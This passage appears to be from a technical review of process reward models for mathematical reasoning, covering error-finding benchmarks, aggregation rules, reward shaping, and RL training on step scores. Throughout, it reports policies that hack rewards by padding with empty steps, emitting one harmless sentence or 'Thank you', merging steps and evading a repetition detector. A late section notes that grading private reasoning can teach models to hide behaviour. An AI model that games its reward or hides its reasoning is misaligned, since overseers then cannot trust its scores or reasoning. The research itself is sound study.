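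A scorer can be much better at finding errors without being much better at choosing answers. Gadetsky and colleagues had several scorers pick the best of eight solutions to problems from three collections. Their own scorer's choices were correct 60.1% of the time. Scorers trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and on the Qwen team's filtered labels reached 60.4% and 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%, so a better scorer could have done noticeably better. To choose well, a scorer only has to rank the eight solutions, which it can do without knowing which line is wrong. Training a policy on the scores has different requirements from both finding errors and choosing answers.

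### How well scorers find errors

The table shows ProcessBench results for the main sources of labels. The underlying models also differ in size and age, so the results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

| Scorer | How it learned to score steps | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B with Math-Shepherd's labels | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | Final answers only | 40.2 |
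| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | No labels | 48.4 |
| Qwen 7B with PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts filtered by a judge | 78.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 32B, eight critiques | Filtered rollouts and written critiques | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | General reasoning model, only prompted | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model, only prompted | 87.9 |

ProcessBench has become a fairly easy test. Weak and middling models wrote its solutions, and only about 10% of its problems are open-ended, meaning they require something like a proof instead of a single answer. On the other 90%, having the correct answer gives a scorer a strong hint about whether the solution is wrong.

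PRMBench instead tests whether a scorer can judge every step, including those after the first error. A language model inserted errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. Inserting errors allows control over what goes wrong, but the errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

*Hard2Verify* uses natural mistakes by much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems, most of them open-ended, from ten recent olympiads and other competitions. Mathematicians graded every step of 200 solutions and also rejected steps that invoked a result without enough justification.

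The labels show that wrong answers can contain correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. All three models tended to begin well and go wrong after a few steps.

Scores drop sharply on this test. When the task is to find the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, falls from 58.0 to 2.5. Part of the drop reflects a stricter standard, since training on problems with short answers does little to teach a scorer to reject a true claim that lacks a proof. Many other failures came from leniency. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one value. The human grader rejected the step, but an open model with 36 billion parameters accepted it.

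Weaker checkers accept more steps. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that, when it judged every step, it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. Average accuracy over all steps would hide this, because 58% of the steps are correct, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 58% of the time.

GPT-5 did best at finding the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. Its F1 rose to 75.7 when the researchers asked it to judge every step and counted the first step it rejected as the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but several weaker models lost points. These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

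Longer reasoning helped too. On the task of judging every step, the open model gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Majority voting over many quick judgements by a smaller version of the model barely helped, although averaging eight critiques had improved Zhao and colleagues' results on ProcessBench. As with votes on final answers, extra votes do not help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

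The three models that wrote the solutions also graded their own work. They graded steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones, and *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a model that approved everything it wrote would agree with the human graders exactly as often as its steps were right. Any ability to spot its own errors would raise its grading accuracy above that rate.

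### Checking proofs with smaller models

If checking is easier than solving, a small model might be able to check the work of a large one. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), using human-graded proofs that models had written for olympiad-level problems. The checkers accepted or rejected each proof as a whole, so the results do not show whether they found the right error.

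The researchers compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 87.7%, and Qwen3.5-35B scored lowest, at 76.6%. When asked the same question three times, the open models were also less consistent, giving three identical verdicts up to 25 percentage points less often.

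Most of the gap came from flawed proofs that the small models accepted. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. Other times it noticed a gap in the proof, filled it with its own argument and gave the proof credit for the repair. Rollouts have a similar problem, since a false step can get a good score when the model that continues from it fixes the error.

Naik and colleagues made use of this habit with a prompt that tells the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any repair. They combined several such prompts into a panel of 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof only if at least eight calls approved it. On one of the three collections, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. Because the panel uses different prompts, its calls are less likely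 to miss the same errors than repeated calls with a single prompt. However, the frontier models did not use the panel, so the comparison does not show that model size no longer matters.

A strict prompt that made models check a proof step by step caught nearly all the flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The researchers suspect that models following this prompt miss the larger structure of a proof, in which a later passage can resolve an apparent error in an earlier one. Some scorers therefore read the later steps before judging an earlier one.

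Even the best of these results leaves many errors undetected when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a checker is right 87.7% of the time on both correct and flawed proofs, and one submitted proof in ten is correct. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts about 88 of the 100 correct ones and 111 of the 900 flawed ones, so more than half of the proofs it accepts are flawed.

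## Combining step scores and training a model on them

The aggregation rule, which turns a solution's step scores into one number, can determine which solution best-of-N selects. It matters even more in reinforcement learning, because the policy can learn to write whatever the rule scores too highly.

### Five aggregation rules

Let r₁ to rₙ be the scores of a solution's n steps. The five common aggregation rules are:

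- sum = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ
- mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- last score = rₙ
- product = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- minimum = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of the wrong price solution 0.98, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95, and the three steps of the right one 0.98, 0.85 and 0.85. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The claim that an equal cut undoes the rise gets the lowest score, but the steps that follow from it score high. The right solution's arithmetic scores in between. The last column of the table shows the results when the wrong solution ends with ten additional empty steps, such as "Let us continue carefully", that score 0.97 each.

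| Rule | Wrong solution | Right solution | Wrong solution with ten empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.58 | 2.68 | 13.28 |
| Mean | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.949 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The wrong solution wins under the sum, the mean and the last score, even though the scorer gave its lowest score, 0.70, to the step that contains the error. Its sum is higher because it has one more step. The mean dilutes the 0.70 with three high scores, and the last score leaves it out. The product and the minimum pick the right solution. Empty steps help the wrong solution under the three rules that already favoured it.

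Which rule makes sense for combining scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Conditional Reward Modeling, a more recent method, bases its scores on conditional probabilities of this kind. If each score is instead the probability that the prefix contains no error, the last score already covers every step, and multiplying would count the same possible error several times. These scores should never rise as steps are added, so a scorer that goes from 0.70 to 0.95 is not estimating that probability consistently. For success estimates, the last score is also the natural choice, because it judges the finished solution.

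Papers therefore combine step scores in different ways. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for the Skywork family of scorers, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for a Qwen scorer trained to find the first error. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the lowest step score as the typical choice for best-of-N.

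Multiplying step scores favors short solutions. Thirty steps scored 0.97 each give a product of about 0.40, while three steps scored 0.75 each give about 0.42, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. This ranking would be right if the scores were exact probabilities, since a longer chain has more chances to fail. But a scorer that never goes above 0.97, even for plainly correct steps, lowers the product by at least 3% for each one. The product also depends on where the step boundaries fall, so splitting a correct step in two can lower it even though the solution's text is the same.

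One correction is to take the nth root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the step scores. This removes the penalty for length, and the right solution to the price problem scores higher than the wrong one, 0.891 to 0.887. But it brings back the dilution, so adding the ten empty steps would raise the wrong solution's score to 0.946.

The minimum is less sensitive to length, but length still affects it. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, about 6% of flawless three-step solutions and 45% of flawless 30-step ones will get low scores. The minimum also treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as a solution with ten.

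### Paying for every step

Zheng and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd as an early system that used step scores directly as reinforcement learning rewards, so the policy could learn from intermediate steps when correct answers were rare.

The usual way to credit a step in reinforcement learning is through its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

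Many systems also reduce the weight of later rewards with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Training then makes a step more likely if its return is higher than a baseline, such as the average return of other solutions to the same problem.

If every score lies between 0 and 1, any extra step raises the total. Even a step the scorer considers almost certainly wrong might add 0.1. The policy can therefore get a higher total by writing many bad steps than by writing a few good ones.

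Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Reaching the goal by chance takes a very long time, so they added a reward for riding towards it. At first, they did not penalize riding away, so the program learned to ride in circles near the start, earning a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

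### Rewards that cancel out

Subtracting the reward on the way back fixes the bicycle problem. If riding 30 metres closer earns 30 points and riding 30 metres further away loses 30, a lap earns zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this idea, now known as potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

The method assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. For a language model, the state is the prefix, and the potential could be a success estimate. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

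Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory from s₀ to sₙ, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, so a detour adds nothing to it. A model's text never returns to an earlier state, since every new word makes the prefix longer, but the cancellation works the same way. An empty step that leaves the success estimate unchanged scores zero, so adding more of them doesn't raise the total.

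Here is the calculation for the wrong price solution, using the success estimates from the eight completions per step and assuming an estimate of 0.75 before the first step:

| Step | Success estimate after the step | Shaping reward | Return from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The price rises to 120 dollars | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.75 |
| 2. An equal cut undoes the rise | 0.625 | −0.25 | −0.875 |
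| 3. So the price returns to 100 dollars | 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| 4. Check: 100 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 100 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Step 2, which introduces the error, has the lowest return. Because the intermediate potentials cancel and the final potential is zero, the return from any step is the true reward minus the success estimate just before that step. When a solution fails, the lowest return therefore goes to the step that the policy took when its estimated chance of success was highest.

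The right solution's shaping rewards also add up to −0.75 if the final potential is again zero. With a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, the right solution totals 0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. The gap is 1, the same as without shaping. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee has several conditions. The true reward must stay, because the shaping rewards alone give every solution to a problem the same total and cannot teach the policy which answers are right. The potential must also be the same, usually zero, at the end of every trajectory. If a system uses the scorer's last score as the final potential, the total becomes that score minus a constant, and the policy can again gain by ending with text the scorer overrates. If the system discounts later rewards, the shaping term must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential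 may depend only on the state, which is true of a prefix's score as long as nobody retrains the scorer during the run.

Under these conditions, even a poor scorer cannot change which policy is best, although it can slow learning. But meeting these conditions requires a reliable check of the final answer, and process reward models are most attractive where no such check exists.

### Repeated steps and two early remedies

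Language models find the same loophole as the bicycle program. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems. The model received one reward for a correct final answer, and a scorer trained on rollout labels gave it another for each step.

The policy soon began writing many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42. Since no step could earn more than 1, the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

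The researchers tested two common precautions on artificially padded solutions, and neither reliably helped. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for every step, but if the penalty is 0.5, a step that scores 0.97 still adds 0.47 to the total. The second divides the total by the number of steps, which is the mean rule again. With enough repetitions of the last sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original.

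Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

A step can then lose points but never gain them. With a threshold of 0.9, the wrong solution to the price problem loses 0.20 on its second step and nothing on the others. The right solution loses 0.05 on each of two steps, so it has the higher total, −0.10 compared with −0.20. Empty steps that score 0.97 add nothing. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because at 1.0 nearly every step would lose points and training would push the policy to write as few steps as possible.

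The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step:

reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The step before the last keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The rewards for the wrong price solution are 0.28, −0.25, 0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.98, the score of the first step.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Shaping rewards a step for raising the score above that of the previous step, while Delta reduces a step's reward if the next step scores higher. Under Delta, the return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, so padding the solution with later steps does not increase it. Unlike shaping, Delta does not give every solution the same total from step scores, because the first step's score still counts.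 The policy can therefore still gain a small, bounded reward by opening with a step that scores well.

The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH when it always wrote its most probable next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answers only | 30.6% |
| Final answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answers and Clip | 30.3% |
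| Final answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training problems, and the decline continued after that. Training with raw step scores more than halved the model's original accuracy, even though correct answers still earned a reward. Using both remedies prevented this, but improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding final answers alone. Adding the corrected step scores generally helped five other Qwen models a little too. These are small models from 2024, and companies now train much stronger ones.

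An outcome reward model added nothing in the same experiment. This makes sense, because it only estimates something that a program could already check.

### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself for much of the reward hacking. They point out that researchers often use the minimum to select solutions, but switch to the sum when they train a policy. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum for both. It credits each step with the lowest score from that step to the end:

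Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if the worst step has not yet come, and 0 afterwards

The steps before the worst one share responsibility for it because they led the model there. The steps after it get a return of zero because they can no longer change the minimum. This assignment also keeps every return within the range of a single score, however many steps the policy writes.

The training procedure works as follows:

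1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a scorer gives every step a score.
2. A program multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores: rᵢ* = wᵢ × rᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/T). The weights in a solution add up to 1.
3. It adds up the weighted scores from each step to the end. When the temperature T is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so this sum gives the minimum rule.
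4. It subtracts a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem, and training makes steps with a positive result more likely and steps with a negative result less likely.

Step 2 lets existing reinforcement learning software use PURE without any other changes. Learnable Credit Assignment uses similar exponential weights, but it uses them to train a scorer instead of a policy.

Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the weighted scores add up to about 0.75 for the wrong price solution and about 0.87 for the right one. The ordinary sums were 3.58 for the wrong solution and 2.68 for the right one, so the weighting reverses the ranking.

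In one example from their training runs, the policy wrote three steps about how it would approach a geometry problem and then six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The scorer gave high scores to the opening and negative scores to the wrong steps. Under the ordinary sum, training made the opening more likely and the attempted solution less likely, which teaches a policy to describe a plan without carrying it out. Under the minimum, training made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

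Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems, using final answers alone, step scores alone, or step scores plus the known answers to a tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Final answers | Step scores | Step scores and 10% of answers |
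|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When step scores were combined with the ordinary sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, whether or not it included known answers, and the average had dropped to around 30% by update 80. When the minimum was used instead, step scores worked about as well as final answers. They also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests, although each update also requires running the scorer.

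The main result of 53.3% depends heavily on one test. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the combined method scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the combined method has almost no lead, with all three methods averaging between 45.3% and 46.0%. With the other two models, it leads by at least 2.5 points on those four tests, which is better evidence that the known answers help. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, which may overstate the performance of methods whose results vary a lot during training.

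Combining step scores by taking their minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores alone, the reward rose and the true accuracy fell sharply at update 270. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every experiment without known answers. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Their scorer reads from left to right and scores each step as it comes, so it cannot detect that nothing will follow a harmless opening. An empty answer also contains no false step to lower the minimum.

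The baseline caused another failure. In one version, the program subtracted the average step score of the other solutions at every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one enormous step. A scorer cannot judge a solution step by step if the policy controls the step boundaries and is rewarded for removing them.

Known answers do not fully protect against this either. In a run that combined known answers with doubled step rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer-checking program marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector, but the policy began to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

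### High rewards for wrong answers

To test the scorers, Tiwari and colleagues first changed existing solutions and measured how much the scores moved, then trained policies on the scores alone.

For the first test, GPT-4o made two kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench. Some changed only the style, such as rewording or lengthening a step. Others damaged the reasoning, such as inserting a false assumption or pairing the solution with a different question. A good scorer's scores should stay the same when only the style changes but shift sharply when the reasoning is damaged.

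Both the Skywork and the Qwen scorer passed the first half of this test, with scores changing by 0.04 or less on average. They were inconsistent on damaged reasoning, and the paper contradicts itself about which kinds of damage each scorer misses. Its text says that Skywork reliably detects a mismatched question and that Qwen largely does not, but its table shows a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Qwen does better on false assumptions according to both the text and the table, but a figure caption says that Qwen misses them. The safest conclusion is that neither scorer caught every kind of damage. In the same table, deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07 on average, so Qwen's score is not a reliable check on whether a solution answers the question.

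The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students. They rewarded it only for its trajectory score, not for correct answers.

With the Skywork scorer, which uses the last step's score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

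The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is not necessarily due to better reasoning. It could come from other features that the scorer rates highly, such as longer calculations. Rewording alone probably explains little of the drop, because it lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02. However, that figure comes from a larger version of the Skywork scorer, so the comparison is not exact.

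The Qwen scorer uses the minimum step score, and the policy trained on it ended up answering every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy dropped to 0%. The sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for the first error does not penalize it. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same failure with a different scorer and a stronger policy, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

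The low accuracy in the Skywork run is weaker evidence. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems before training, so it rarely writes a correct solution for training to reinforce. The researchers did not report training the same policy with a reward for correct answers, and that run might also have made little progress. The experiment shows that the reward can rise a lot without any real improvement, but a stronger policy on easier problems might have improved its reasoning as well as its style.

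The two runs also show why changing the aggregation rule is not enough. Using the last step's score can reward a bad solution that ends impressively, and using the minimum score can reward the model for writing an empty sentence. To rule out the empty sentence, the reward has to depend on some property of the whole trajectory, such as whether it reaches an answer.

### The case against process rewards

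The best-known case against training on step scores comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name, the company listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to produce in large numbers.
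- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but argued that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for these attempts and said its failures did not prove that the approach could not work.

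Later experiments on balance support the third objection. Every policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone eventually exploited the scorer. But before that, these policies had improved about as much as those trained on final answers. Someone could therefore stop training in time, provided they check some final answers to notice when accuracy starts to fall. Cheng and colleagues recorded this accuracy throughout, even in the runs that did not use it for training.

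DeepSeek's alternative has limits too. It rewarded answers that a program could check, or that a language model could compare with a known answer. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this comparison works best for short, well-defined answers and generalises poorly to open-ended or long-form writing. For a research proof or a long report, there may be no known answer. The objections to step scores still apply, but rewarding the outcome then also requires a judge that the policy can learn to fool.

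Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a less well-known set of failures in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small Qwen models on artificial puzzles, some of them unsolvable from the information given. In one set of puzzles, the model had to work out the price of a dish from comparisons between dishes, or answer "Unknown" if a necessary comparison was missing.

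The researchers tried many kinds of process reward. They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or special marker, and scored the steps with a language model, with a measure of the policy's uncertainty, or by comparing intermediate values with the correct ones. They also tried several ways of combining these scores with the reward for the final answer. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal for any of the three models on either set of puzzles.

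The comparison with correct values is the most surprising failure, because it does not depend on a learned scorer that the policy could fool, so errors in the scorer cannot be the only obstacle. But the researchers describe these attempts in a short appendix without figures, and their largest model had only 3 billion parameters. They also note that even a reward that looked plausible for one kind of puzzle did not carry over to the other.

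In the end, it helped to add a correct worked solution to each group of solutions that the policy wrote. The training method compares solutions within a group, so the policy learns nothing when all of them are wrong and get the same reward. A correct solution gives the method something to compare them with. On the price puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% accuracy with the added solutions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 50.0% because it always answered "Unknown". This approach works only if someone already has a correct solution to every training problem.

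### Training a scorer against an opponent

One way to address the risk that a policy will exploit a scorer's weaknesses is to find those weaknesses first. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a scorer against a second model, the generator, whose task was to fool it. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

The generator is trained to turn a correct step from a worked solution into a wrong one that looks right. The scorer then judges whether the step is correct. The generator gets +1 if the step is wrong and the scorer accepts it, 0 if the scorer catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The scorer gets +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for an incorrect one. As the scorer improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. Half of the scorer's training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier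 versions of the generator, so that the scorer can still catch older kinds of errors.

The method does not need human step labels because a program decides whether an altered step is wrong. The program compares the step's wording, names, numbers, and order of operations with those of the original. It could mistake a correct step for a wrong one if the step takes an unusual approach.

Juneja and colleagues tested the scorer by using it to guide other models as they solved problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing scorer, but some of the paper's averages do not match its individual results, especially for one of the four guided models. A plain average of the five mathematics tests gives improvements of 1.8 to 2.9 points over the best competing scorer in the main comparison. For one of the four models,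 the scorer improved results by only 1.1 points over letting the model judge its own attempts.

These results do not show that the scorer would withstand reinforcement learning, because the researchers did not train a policy on its scores. The generator also loses a point whenever it writes a correct step, so its training discourages steps that are true but useless. The policies that Cheng and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues trained learned to write such steps. A generator that could also add empty steps, or stop before reaching an answer, would help train the scorer against these tricks, but the program that judges the steps would then have to recognise when a true step contributes nothing.

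### What happens to readable reasoning

Training on step scores can also have a drawback that accuracy does not measure. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, and the people and systems that oversee them can check it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. Checking it is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

If a grader scores a policy's private reasoning during training, the policy learns to write reasoning that scores well. It may stop doing what the grader penalizes, or it may keep doing it and stop writing about it. The score improves in both cases, but in the second, overseers lose information about the behavior. For this reason, OpenAI keeps private reasoning from automated graders (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, September 2026). A process reward model can then score only the visible solution and the policy's actions,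 although many of the mistakes it could help correct may first appear in the private reasoning.

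## Scoring a step in the light of the whole trajectory

A score based only on the text up to a step cannot show whether a harmless opening will lead to a correct answer. Several newer methods therefore score a step using information beyond the step itself, such as the final outcome, later steps, or how much the step changes the chance of success.

### Rewarding progress

A success estimate mixes the quality of the latest step with the promise the solution already had. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, separate the two by scoring each step on its progress:

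progress of step t = success estimate after step t − success estimate before step t

In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the advantage. Zhao and colleagues used the ratio of the same two numbers to label steps. Lu et al. (2024) found in *AutoPSV* that changes in the confidence of a verifier trained only on final answers can reveal errors in the steps.

The difference matters in guided search. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a search has two partial solutions, A and B, samples three next steps for each, and can keep two of the six.

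| Partial solution | Estimate before the step | Estimate after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A search that goes by the success estimate keeps 0.70 and 0.55. Both continue A, although the step to 0.55 made A worse, and B is lost. A search that goes by progress keeps the best step from each. It gives up a solution with a 55% chance for one with a 50% chance, and in return it can still explore two different approaches. Setlur and colleagues combine the two quantities:

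score = success estimate + α × progress

If the same estimates serve for both terms, B's best step overtakes A's second-best once α exceeds 0.2.

To apply the formula, Setlur and colleagues measure the chance of success of a separate model, the prover, which completes the solution from before and after each step. In reinforcement learning, adding the policy's own progress would only strengthen the existing training signal by a factor of 1 + α. The policy's estimated chance of success before a step is the same for every possible next step, so subtracting it doesn't change which steps training favours.

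A prover can also be too strong to be useful. In another of their examples, the policy has to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One candidate step doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which eliminates y. Another incorrectly derives 10x + 9y = 25 from the two equations. A very strong prover finds x = 1, y = 7 from either step, because it discards the false equation and starts again, so both steps make zero progress. Both also make zero progress under a very weak prover, which fails from either one. A useful prover succeeds from the good step and fails from the bad one.

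One way to build a prover is to let the policy try K times and keep its best attempt. If the policy solves the problem with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 10% to 20%. The progress is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.25 with four and only 0.03 with 32, because 32 attempts nearly always include a success even when p is 10%. Setlur and colleagues found that values of K above 1 but not too large worked best. They also found that a prover weaker than the policy can still help improve the policy, as long as the prover's success rate differs between the policy's good steps and its bad ones.

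Using a strong prover's success estimate directly, without subtracting the estimate before the step, led to reward hacking. Setlur and colleagues report that the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem as easily from the rephrased question as from the original, so rephrasing scored almost full marks, whereas subtracting the earlier estimate would have given it a score of zero.

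Rewarding progress looks like potential-based shaping, but the paper's formula credits each step only with its own progress. If it also counted the progress of later steps, the intermediate estimates would cancel, and the model would learn nothing from the bonus that it doesn't already learn from the final answer. Leaving later steps out lets the model learn something new from the bonus, but the guarantee that shaping cannot change the best policy no longer applies.

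Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict a prover's progress and tested them on Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, a search guided by these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the progress scores made training five to six times more sample-efficient than outcome rewards did and improved accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier scorers trained on automatic labels had gained only 1–2% over outcome reward models. The search comparison changes both the scorer and how it is used, so it overstates the benefit of measuring progress if guided search would also have helped with another scorer. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

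Setlur and colleagues allow incorrect steps to be rewarded. They argue that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, so a progress score can be positive for a false statement that happens to help.

### Consistent estimates along a trajectory

Progress is the difference between two estimates, so noise in either can hide it. If each estimate can be off by 0.1, a true gain of 0.05 may look like a loss.

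Ordinary reward models for chatbots are especially noisy in the middle of a response. They learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked the better one, and training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, which trains the same kind of model to predict its final score from every earlier point:

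score of a prefix = average final score over the ways the response could continue

The method adds two penalties to the usual training. One is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each score and the next. The penalties use squared differences because the average of the later scores minimises them. If three of four continuations end with a score of 1 and the fourth with 0, the best single prediction for their shared prefix is 0.75. Both penalties hold the later score fixed, so training moves the earlier score towards it. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its final score easier to predict but less accurate.

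With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method picked the better of two responses from their first halves 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model. On complete responses they were almost equal, at 93.6% and 93.5%. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. It can recover because Nikulkov's score predicts how the model will rate the finished response, whereas a score for whether the prefix is free of error could not rise again after the mistake.

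That makes it a weak error detector on its own. A version with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics solutions labelled only by their final answers, reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench. This was slightly higher than the 43.2 of the best comparable method in the paper, but the best scorers trained with step labels do far better.

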